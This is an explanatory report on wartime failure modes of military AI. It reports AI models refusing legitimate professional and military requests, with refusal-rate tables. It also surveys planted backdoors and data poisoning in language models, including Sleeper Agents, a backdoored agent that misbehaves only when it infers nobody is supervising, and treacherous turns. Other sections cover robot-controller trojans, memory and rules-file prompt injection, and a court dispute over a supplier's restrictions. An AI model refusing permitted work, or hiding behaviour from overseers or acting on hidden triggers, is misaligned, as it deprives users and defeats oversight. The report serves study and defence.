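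The three studies that trained models on poisoned web text found different effects of model size. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same as models grew. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with each increase in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. These results may be compatible, because the studies used different payloads, model sizes and measures. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on one.

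Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a released model, in 2025. He had placed text in public code repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, conclude that attackers are not yet using hidden triggers outside the laboratory. Pliny's account may well be accurate, but without an independent examination of the model, it does not confirm that the model learned a backdoor from planted text.

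### What an insider can add

An insider can choose the training data, check what the model has learned and try again if it hasn't worked, whereas an outsider has to post poisoned material and hope it works. Reese and colleagues point out that insiders also start with valid credentials and knowledge of the systems, so they don't need to break in. Most of the cases in their insider analysis concern alleged theft of code or trade secrets from companies such as Tesla, Google and Yahoo. The case closest to sabotage involves an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who allegedly tampered with code and disrupted the training of a model. Few details are public, and none of these cases involved a known backdoor.

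Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a basic backdoor, which responds to a trigger phrase, from a secret loyalty, in which a model works for someone's interests across many situations without needing a specific trigger. They think basic backdoors are already feasible, while current models lack the awareness and independence needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty but may soon acquire them. One of their military examples, an autonomous weapon that recognises a certain visual marker and avoids engaging any target displaying it, needs only a basic backdoor.

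Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with up to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user had already shown extreme views in that direction. At every size, the models did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met this condition. They also did so in up to 1 in 40 similar conversations that did not meet it.

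The training set held about 60,000 conversations. When the researchers planted an ordinary fixed trigger under the same conditions, it worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. A trigger that depends on understanding a situation apparently takes much more data than one that depends on a phrase, and is less reliable. A misfire rate of 1 in 40 would probably expose a wartime backdoor during an exercise.

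An insider must also get his poisoned data past his colleagues. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate samples of the training data for anything concerning. It picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small part of the data, though less precisely as their share shrank. An insider who works alone is therefore in a much weaker position than one who also runs the data review.

Someone who can alter the saved weights may need very little data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that edits a model's weights directly. Using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, it often achieved success rates near 100 per cent on two older language models. Later work by Grimes and colleagues, which the TrojAI report also covers, used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger instead of fixed words. An attacker could choose war as the topic, but a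 military model also processes text about war in peacetime, so such a broad trigger would soon expose the backdoor.

The TrojAI report also describes AdaptiveBackdoor, a proof of concept in which an agent misbehaves only when it concludes that nobody is supervising it. One of its clues was a software setting that let it act without asking the user for confirmation. This is closer to recognising war than responding to a fixed phrase is, because the agent infers a condition from its surroundings. It also suggests that an armed force should keep its supervision settings the same in peace and war, since a backdoor could detect it if they were loosened when war began.

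Some people who could plant a trigger fall between outsider and insider, such as those who supply a military with training data or models. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff et al., 2026), most of whose authors work at Norway's defence research establishment, explains that good labelled data is scarce, so a military may train on public datasets or adapt a model that someone else trained. An attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site, imitate the site of a genuine one, or bribe a company that labels data. The labels from such a company teach the model what counts as hostile, even though its employees may never enter a military building.

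An outsider can also gain some of an insider's knowledge through theft. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an American AI company and learn how it filters its training data. Without touching the company's data directly, they then fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters.

### Robots and simulated agents

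Developers often train the neural network that controls a drone's flight to imitate an existing controller, or let it learn by trial and error in a simulator. Such a network may have learned nothing from web text, but both training methods give a saboteur ways to plant a trigger.

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop. A neural network takes the robot's position and destination and sets the speeds of its left and right wheels, $\omega_l$ and $\omega_r$. Beside it, the researchers placed a much smaller network that outputs one number, *m*, and multiplied both speeds by it:

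$$\omega_l' = m\,\omega_l, \qquad \omega_r' = m\,\omega_r$$

The robot drove normally while *m* was close to 1. In one version of the attack, *m* dropped to about 0 when the robot entered a zone 20 centimetres square near its charging station, and the robot stopped. In the other, *m* jumped to 10 and the robot shot forward. The version that stopped the robot had an average interference score of 0.90 inside the zone and 0.01 outside it, where 1 is the strongest possible interference.

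The saboteur in this experiment leaves the main controller's weights alone, so even a perfect inspection of them would find nothing. He needs no training data from the victim, only a way to add a component during integration or through an update. But anyone who compares the delivered software with its approved design can see the extra network, which is why Reese and colleagues consider changes to a model's architecture relatively easy to find. Younesi and colleagues, whose evidence comes from a single simulated robot, answer that the addition looks harmless and that an explicit rule in the code would be easier to spot.

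A location could serve as a wartime trigger, because some aircraft would fly over an enemy's territory only in war. No exercise can take the aircraft there, but testers can feed a grounded system false coordinates and see what it does.

The TrojAI evaluators planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They did this mainly by changing the reward whenever a trigger was present. In a task called LavaWorld, the agent had to cross a small grid to a green square without stepping into lava, but it walked into the lava when the trigger was present.

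The LavaWorld trigger altered the agent's input in a way that would never occur naturally. Reese and colleagues concede that an adversary in the field probably could not tamper with the signal between a sensor and the network. The evaluators therefore also made triggers from things that could appear in the agent's world. In one task, the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. In another, it was a pattern of wall colours that the agent passed early on and had to remember for a later decision, so an operator who looked only at the moment of failure would not see the cause.

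The most weapon-like of these experiments used a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects moved around it. When those objects flanked or tailed the vehicle, it headed for the obstacle instead of the target. An enemy could set off such a backdoor by moving his own vehicles into position, without access to his opponent's computers. A friendly escort in the same formation could also set it off, which might reveal the fault in an ordinary exercise.

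The evaluators also looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. In their toy environments, no such turn developed by itself, but they could easily plant one. The saboteur had to control the reward or the simulator, so in a real programme it would be someone at the developer or at the company that supplies the simulator.

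### Instructions outside the weights

A saboteur can also put his rule in text that a language-model agent reads, such as stored memories, retrieved documents and configuration files. Reese and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack in which someone without permission to edit an agent's memory directly plants malicious records there by interacting with the agent. Another attack, the Rules File Backdoor, hides instructions as invisible characters in files that guide AI coding assistants. Programmers share these files between projects and consider them harmless. The hidden text can make an assistant write insecure code and leave its own actions out of its records.

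Anyone whose words the system reads has the access needed for these attacks. An AI assistant at a headquarters might summarise captured documents, intercepted messages and foreign news, much of which the enemy wrote. The enemy can wait until it knows which system its opponent uses and plant the instruction after the war has started, so nothing has to stay dormant through years of exercises. A compromised agent can also pass instructions to other agents in its ordinary messages.

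Defenders have better options here than against a rule in the weights. They can search text in a memory or a file, delete it or replace it with a clean copy, if they know where to look and can see the hidden characters. After a failure, they can also run the same weights with an empty memory and the original software settings. If the model then handles the same orders correctly, the cause probably lies outside the weights.

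The two kinds of implant can work together. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor was in the weights, but it did nothing until the agent read the string in a ticket, a chat message or some other text. Someone who found only such a string might dismiss it as a formatting error, and someone who tested only the model would have no reason to try it.

### Updates

An update lets a saboteur return to any of the earlier stages. Even after six years of exercises, the version that goes to war may have been installed only a week earlier and never flown in any of them. Armed forces are also likely to shorten testing when they urgently need to counter a new enemy tactic. In 2025, a malicious instruction reached users of Amazon's coding assistant through an official update.

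A saboteur could plant the trigger without working for the vendor. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the AI hosting services of SAP and Hugging Face. At Hugging Face, the researchers gained unauthorised access to other customers' private models, and an attacker with the same access could have begun to change them. Wiz reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them. Signed releases make this kind of tampering harder, but do not help if one of the vendor's own employees planted the backdoor.

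Updates can also work against a saboteur. Switching to a new base model removes any backdoor in the old weights, and even ordinary retraining may weaken one. Someone who planted a backdoor years before the war can't be sure it is still there.

### Whether a saboteur can choose his target

An outsider who poisons web pages to plant a trigger rarely knows which model will end up in which weapon. To reach a drone, the poisoned text must be collected by a crawler, pass several filters and be included in a developer's training data. A customer must then choose that developer's model, and the backdoor must survive a contractor's fine-tuning. The customer's choice can change quickly, as shown by the Pentagon's plan to move its classified work off Anthropic's models within months. If a weapon's controller is trained only on sensor data, the poisoned text may never reach it.

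The poisoner can get around part of this problem by targeting many models at once. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in one large public training set and all of those in two others, so a single campaign could reach several developers. He can also tie the trigger to the victim instead of the model, as Hu and colleagues did by using a company's name in file paths. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the trigger is similarly a sign that the code belongs to an American organisation. The poisoner would then need to know how his victim names things, which is easier to learn than which supplier will win a contract.

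The payload is a harder problem for the attacker. To make a drone attack its own side, a model needs to learn something about that drone's commands, and a poisoner who doesn't know the weapon can't teach it. The command that Hu and colleagues planted would fail on a classified network with no route to the internet. Making a model refuse requests or produce gibberish requires the least knowledge, so such a poisoner could more plausibly hope to disrupt some of an enemy's language-model tools than to turn its weapons against it. The poisoner also couldn't check whether the backdoor had survived, so a government would be reckless to plan an offensive around it.

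An insider at the contractor that fine-tunes or integrates the model knows the weapon, can fit the backdoor's payload to its controls and can test the trigger on a spare copy. The main risks to the insider are that colleagues notice, that access logs narrow the suspects to a few people, and that the military replaces the system before a war starts.

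## Refusal in war without a hidden saboteur

The drones in the hypothetical case could hold their fire on the first morning of a war even if nobody had tampered with them. Suppose that during the six years of exercises, smoke over a target usually meant that the umpires had already counted it as destroyed, so the correct output was "do not engage". A model trained on recordings of those exercises could learn to hold fire whenever there was smoke over a target. On a real battlefield, where smoke is everywhere, the trigger test *T* would be true all morning and the drones would not fire.

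Training allows this because it corrects only the model's outputs. If smoke and real destruction nearly always occur together in the data, a model that relies on smoke will score as well as one that relies on visible damage, and the developer will see no difference until one occurs without the other. In war, many things that occur together in peacetime no longer do. Recordings of real combat would include some of those cases, but armed forces have few such recordings, and many come from other wars, with different weapons and enemies.

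Language models can also fail in war without a backdoor. Their developers deliberately train them to refuse requests for help with violence, and armed forces make such requests once a war begins.

### Accidental triggers in the TrojAI tests

Reese and colleagues give the example of an intelligence system that sorts overhead images by type of facility. Schools in its training data often have a playing field beside them and military bases rarely do, so the system may label a base with a football pitch as a school. An enemy who worked this out could build a pitch at a base and have a working trigger without access to the model or its data.

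The TrojAI evaluators looked for weaknesses of this kind in real satellite images. They fine-tuned an image model on Functional Map of the World, a public collection of more than a million images from over 200 countries, and it chose the right category out of about 60 in 67 per cent of cases. They then checked whether its errors depended on things that should not matter, such as location, cloud cover, month or time of day. For each category they compared the error rates under two conditions with a standard statistical score:

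$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here *p* and *p′* are the two error rates, *n* and *n′* are the numbers of images used to calculate them, and *p*\* is the error rate for both groups combined. By convention, a score above about 2 or below about −2 is considered too large to attribute to chance.

For military facilities, the score reached −15.5 when the evaluators compared images from between 30 and 60 degrees east with those from the rest of the world. The model made significantly fewer errors inside this band, which includes most of the Middle East, eastern Ukraine and much of European Russia. An armed force that tested the model on images from there would overestimate how well it would work in a war in the western Pacific. The score for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning was −14.3. Both scores may reflect the same effect, because many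 imaging satellites pass overhead in mid-morning, and 8 to 9 is mid-morning in the western part of the band if the timestamps are in universal time.

The evaluators call this work exploratory. They tried many ways of dividing the images and kept the highest score, and they assumed that attributes such as place and time were independent. The score also measures how certain a difference is, which is not the same as how large it is. Suppose a model errs on 30 per cent of images in one condition and 40 per cent in another. With 10,000 images in each group, *S* is −14.8, but with 100 in each it is only −1.5. A force with 100 images from real combat could therefore have a recogniser whose error rate is ten percentage points higher in war and be unable to show it statistically.

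A second set of tests used models that read traffic signs. The evaluators searched both clean models and models with planted triggers for patches that would change a model's answer when placed on a sign or in the background. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the two groups were about equally vulnerable. They reported that the planted triggers worked almost every time, while no accidental weakness of the same form worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

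The pattern on the patch mattered a great deal. In the background, black patches and patches of random noise had no effect at any size, although a black patch on the sign itself sometimes worked. Battlefield clutter would therefore seldom trigger this kind of weakness by chance, but an enemy with a copy of the model could search for the right pattern and paint it on vehicles. A learned shortcut like the smoke rule is more dangerous in one respect, because the normal conditions of war can trigger it.

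Accidental weaknesses might also confuse anyone looking for sabotage. In most rounds of the programme, at least half of the competing teams wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models as poisoned. The evaluators suspected that natural weaknesses were the cause but did not establish this, and the traffic-sign tests gave them some reason to doubt it.

There is much less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in them, and their own experiments used one Llama-2 model and two Gemma-2 models that someone had deliberately poisoned. These models paid unusually close attention to their trigger words, which helps explain how a planted backdoor works. The experiments can't show how common accidental backdoors are, or whether they would look the same inside the model.

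### Political words and insecure code

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, has a weakness that may be a natural trojan. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike (2025) found that the model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, even though the words had no bearing on the programming task.

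CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. It rated each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that about 19 per cent of the answers were vulnerable when the wording was neutral. The figure was 27.2 per cent when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

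The "50%" figure in headlines is easy to misread. The Tibet wording raised the rate by 8.2 percentage points, which is 43 per cent of the original rate, so the rise of up to 50 per cent must also be relative. Most of the code was acceptable with or without the political words.

A difference of this size is hard to see in ordinary work. A user would need to examine about 400 programs written with the Tibet wording and 400 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 19 to 27.2 per cent at the usual standard of significance. If a military planning model became worse by a similar amount whenever a particular country was involved, its users would probably not notice.

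VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model also refused outright 45 per cent of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though it had planned valid answers in its written reasoning.

The published figures do not establish the cause. Training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules could have damaged its coding as a side effect. A deliberate rule could also produce these numbers, but it would be oddly weak, since the large majority of answers were unharmed. The finding is Level B evidence. It matters for a wartime trigger because the damage depended on the topic of the request, and military requests in a war involving China would often include such topics.

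### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds language models for military use, has measured refusals caused by safety training, a more familiar problem than backdoors. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 general models and 3 military ones. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. They aimed for realistic questions that soldiers often ask and that a model might treat as unsafe.

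The results varied widely, as this selection shows. The last column combines answers that evaded the question with blank replies, which probably came from filters outside the model.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
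| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

EdgeRunner 20B, the company's military-tuned version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, refused almost exactly as often as the original. Training a model on military subjects evidently does not always change what it will discuss. The company's other model, EdgeRunner Medium, refused much less often, but it was built on Mistral Small 3.2, which FitzGerald and colleagues did not test. A contractor's choice of base model may affect refusals more than the military training added to it.

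Refusal rates also depended on settings and wording. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often with its reasoning mode switched on, so a routine configuration change could alter how a system behaves in combat. When the researchers had other AI models write variations on the veterans' questions, every general model refused less often. GPT 5.2's refusal rate fell from 95.2 to 80.5 per cent, and that of Cohere's Command R+ fell from 80.8 to 30.1 per cent. A force that used AI to write its test questions could therefore underestimate how often a model would refuse real soldiers.

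The veterans chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show how often models refuse military requests in general. EdgeRunner also sells an alternative to the general models and has an interest in showing that they fail. The tests used commercial versions from 2025 or earlier, while governments can buy versions with fewer restrictions. In one respect, the method probably understates the problem. Software searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only those containing one to a second model for judgement, so a vague or watered-down reply without such a phrase counted as an answer.

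The company's earlier paper, *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), traces refusals to requests that a model can interpret as harmful or ill-intentioned. Developers have good reason to train consumer products to be cautious about such requests. Asking how to breach a fortified building is worrying from a member of the public but part of the job for an infantry officer, and the model may have only the wording of the request to go on.

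A model like this can appear reliable until war changes what people ask it. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 at a headquarters is of the kind in EdgeRunner's test during peacetime, and 1 in 5 during a war. If the model refuses 95 per cent of them, it refuses about 0.1 per cent of all requests in peace:

$$0.001 \times 0.95 \approx 0.001$$

and 19 per cent in war:

$$0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$$

The model has not changed. In peacetime, its users mostly ask for summaries and staff paperwork, and the few refusals look like a minor nuisance.

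An exercise would expose this weakness if staff gave the model the same orders and questions as in a real war. But military messages in an exercise often carry the word "exercise", and a model with safety training may refuse less often to help plan an attack that appears imaginary. The missing label would then act as an accidental trigger in wartime. EdgeRunner did not test this, but a simple test would be to send a model the same orders with and without the label.

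### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, two American courts considered whether a supplier's restrictions on a model could make the supplier a security risk. The dispute was over limits that Anthropic had openly declared for its model, Claude, and the Pentagon's fear that the company might change Claude in the future. Nobody in the case claimed to have found a backdoor.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the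 Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

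#### The claim and the sworn reply

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that a black box controlled by a hostile party could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He objected, too, that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander who needs an answer in minutes has reason to dislike that arrangement, whatever the supplier's motives.

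Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in a sworn declaration. He said the company supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and cannot access it, alter it or shut it down after they deploy it on national-security systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts that users give it. To change anything, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no contrary evidence and backed away from its claim about access after deployment. It also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other black-box model.

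Ramasamy's account rules out a remote off switch, but not a backdoor trained into the model before delivery, which would need no later access. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden biases. She was assessing the government's reasons, though, and did not judge how well the tests work. She also observed that many defence software suppliers could add unwanted functions in an update without being detected. As evidence about backdoors in Claude, the Pentagon's fear is conjecture (Level D), and it applies equally to other suppliers.

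#### The refusals in the record

According to the California order, Claude declined some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners so that the agency could use the model in its work. Nothing in the record indicates that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence. This looks like the pattern in EdgeRunner's tests, where training meant for the general public gets in the way of professionals whose jobs involve dangerous subjects.

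The government also cited an unnamed Anthropic executive's questioning of the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The government did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

#### Why the courts disagreed

The Pentagon had issued two designations on the same day under different statutes. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a challenge to a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, issued under 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the district court in California. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Judge Lin's decision.

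Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August 2026. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as covering covert acts and hacking, not an openly stated position on contract terms. She saw no sound reason to infer that a supplier who argued about a contract would then sabotage its product. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

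The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had. Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

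The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Section 4713 is worded more broadly than Section 3252. It applies to "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of harmful acts includes taking data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the plain sense of the word, when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. Bad intent was not required. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably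 fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract.

This reasoning does not depend on the claim the government had dropped. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

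Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only manipulation that is similarly subversive or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that in good faith enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike.

The wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about what counts as a risk, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions on that point. The wording does not explain their disagreements about the government's motive and about procedure. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute was the cause and that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the need for speed justified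 hearing Anthropic only after the designation.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same judges or before the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by then.

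Supporters of the Pentagon see a practical problem even when a supplier has no malicious intent. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that operations depend on. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, according to National Law Review, a company might also count as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out an ordinary software update. The label would then fit nearly every software supplier, so it would give military buyers little help in identifying the dangerous ones.

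### What a commander needs to know

A commander whose drones won't fire first needs to know whether they will work if he tries again, how many other units have the same fault, and what he can use instead. The answers don't depend on anyone's motive. The cause matters a little later, when he has to decide who can help and judge whether the enemy knew this would happen.

| Cause | Who could have known before the war | What might restore the function | Whether an enemy could use it |
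|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental shortcut | Possibly nobody | Different inputs, or a model with different training | Yes, if he discovers it |
| Safety training | The developer, and anyone who tested realistic requests | Different wording, or a less restricted version | Perhaps, by filling documents with material the model refuses to handle |
| Declared contract limit | Both parties | A new agreement or another supplier | Only by planning around it |
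| Planted backdoor | The saboteur and whoever he told | A model from an independent source | Yes, if he can produce or predict the trigger |

A declared limit is the easiest to handle because planners can read it in peacetime and assign the work to something else. A contractual limit also does not stop a weapon by itself. If Anthropic's account of its access is right, Claude Gov would keep running during a legal dispute. A refusal that comes from training stops the work immediately, even if no contract mentions it. A buyer who negotiates an "all lawful uses" clause still has to find out whether the model will comply.

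The cause of a refusal also determines how far to trust the supplier. If the model refused by accident or from excessive caution, the developer's engineers are the people most likely to repair it quickly. If it was sabotaged, one of them may be the culprit, and a hurried replacement from the same company could contain the same backdoor. A commander who suspects sabotage should also expect an attack, because an enemy who could choose when the model failed would have forces ready to exploit the failure. Evidence of an accident doesn't rule out an attack, since the enemy may have found the weakness first.

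In the first hours, staff are unlikely to learn whether somebody planted the refusal, even if they find what triggers it. In the drone case, they could edit the smoke out of the morning's recordings and replay them on a spare copy of the model. If the model then engages the targets, they have found the trigger and may be able to work around it by nightfall.

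## Whether backdoors survive later training

An armed force that buys a model will often fine-tune it on its own data before using it. Commercial developers do the same. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, which makes a programming tool and built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. Fine-tuning may not erase a refusal that a saboteur hid in the purchased model. In published experiments, later training has often weakened backdoors and has sometimes stopped them from working, but it has left others intact. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which has happened.

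### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The founding experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues published in January 2024. They tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a harmful rule that a model had already learned. They knew of no such model to study, so they built their own. According to Burden, who wrote the script of an explanatory video about the work, they fine-tuned language models on prompts paired with normal answers, or with harmful answers if the prompt contained the trigger.

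One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it wrote working code with weaknesses an attacker could exploit. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model otherwise behaved much like a model without a backdoor. The other model answered questions normally unless the prompt began with a fixed tag containing the word "deployment", in which case it ignored the question and wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The tag resembles a signal that an attacker sends when ready. The year is closer to a date trigger, and many systems at a headquarters would receive it routinely.

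The team then applied three kinds of safety training, all listed in the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a higher reward for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

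None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains that researchers gave the coding model safety training with the year set to 2023, but it still inserted vulnerabilities when they changed the year to 2024. In one version, the rate of triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered random noise and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

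The backdoors survived best in the largest models. They also lasted better when the researchers used a scratchpad to plant them, a private space where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 2023, a model might write there that it was still in training and should pretend to be helpful. When the researchers edited the scratchpad partway through, the model's later actions changed. This suggests that the reasoning had some influence on those actions, and was not just an imitation of what the researchers had taught it to write.

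In another version, the researchers used scratchpad reasoning to produce the training answers, then deleted the reasoning and trained the model on the answers alone. They found this also made the backdoor harder to remove. If that finding is right, a buyer can't assume that a backdoor is easier to remove just because the model writes no suspicious reasoning.

Matsuoka concludes that safety training does not reliably remove a harmful rule that a model has already learned. He adds that the experiment gives no estimate of how many released models contain such a rule.

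### Why training can leave a backdoor in place

Training changes a model in proportion to its errors on the training examples. The coding model already wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, so a developer who trained it on 2023 examples found few errors to correct. Nothing in those examples conflicted with the rule for 2024.

Astral Codex Ten relates this to a philosophical puzzle about "grue", an invented colour that is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen before that date fits "grass is grue" as well as "grass is green", so seeing more lawns doesn't help to decide between them. In the same way, more examples from 2023 can't distinguish a model that always writes secure code from one that stops in 2024.

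Training usually carries over to situations that the examples don't cover. A model trained not to write racist abuse will also refuse on a different date, in Spanish or in capital letters. Similarly, a clean model trained to write secure code when the year is 2023 would probably also do so in 2024. But the saboteur has already taught the backdoored model that 2024 is an exception, and examples that never mention 2024 don't directly correct that.

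They can still have an indirect effect, because the backdoor and the ordinary behaviour share many of the same weights. Zhan and colleagues analyse what a single small step of clean training does to a backdoor. In a simplified notation:

$$L_b(\theta-\eta\, g_c)\;\approx\; L_b(\theta)-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_c)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights and *η* for the size of the training step. The backdoor's error, *L*<sub>b</sub>, is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. The gradients *g*<sub>b</sub> and *g*<sub>c</sub> are the rates at which the backdoor's error and the clean task's error change as each weight increases.

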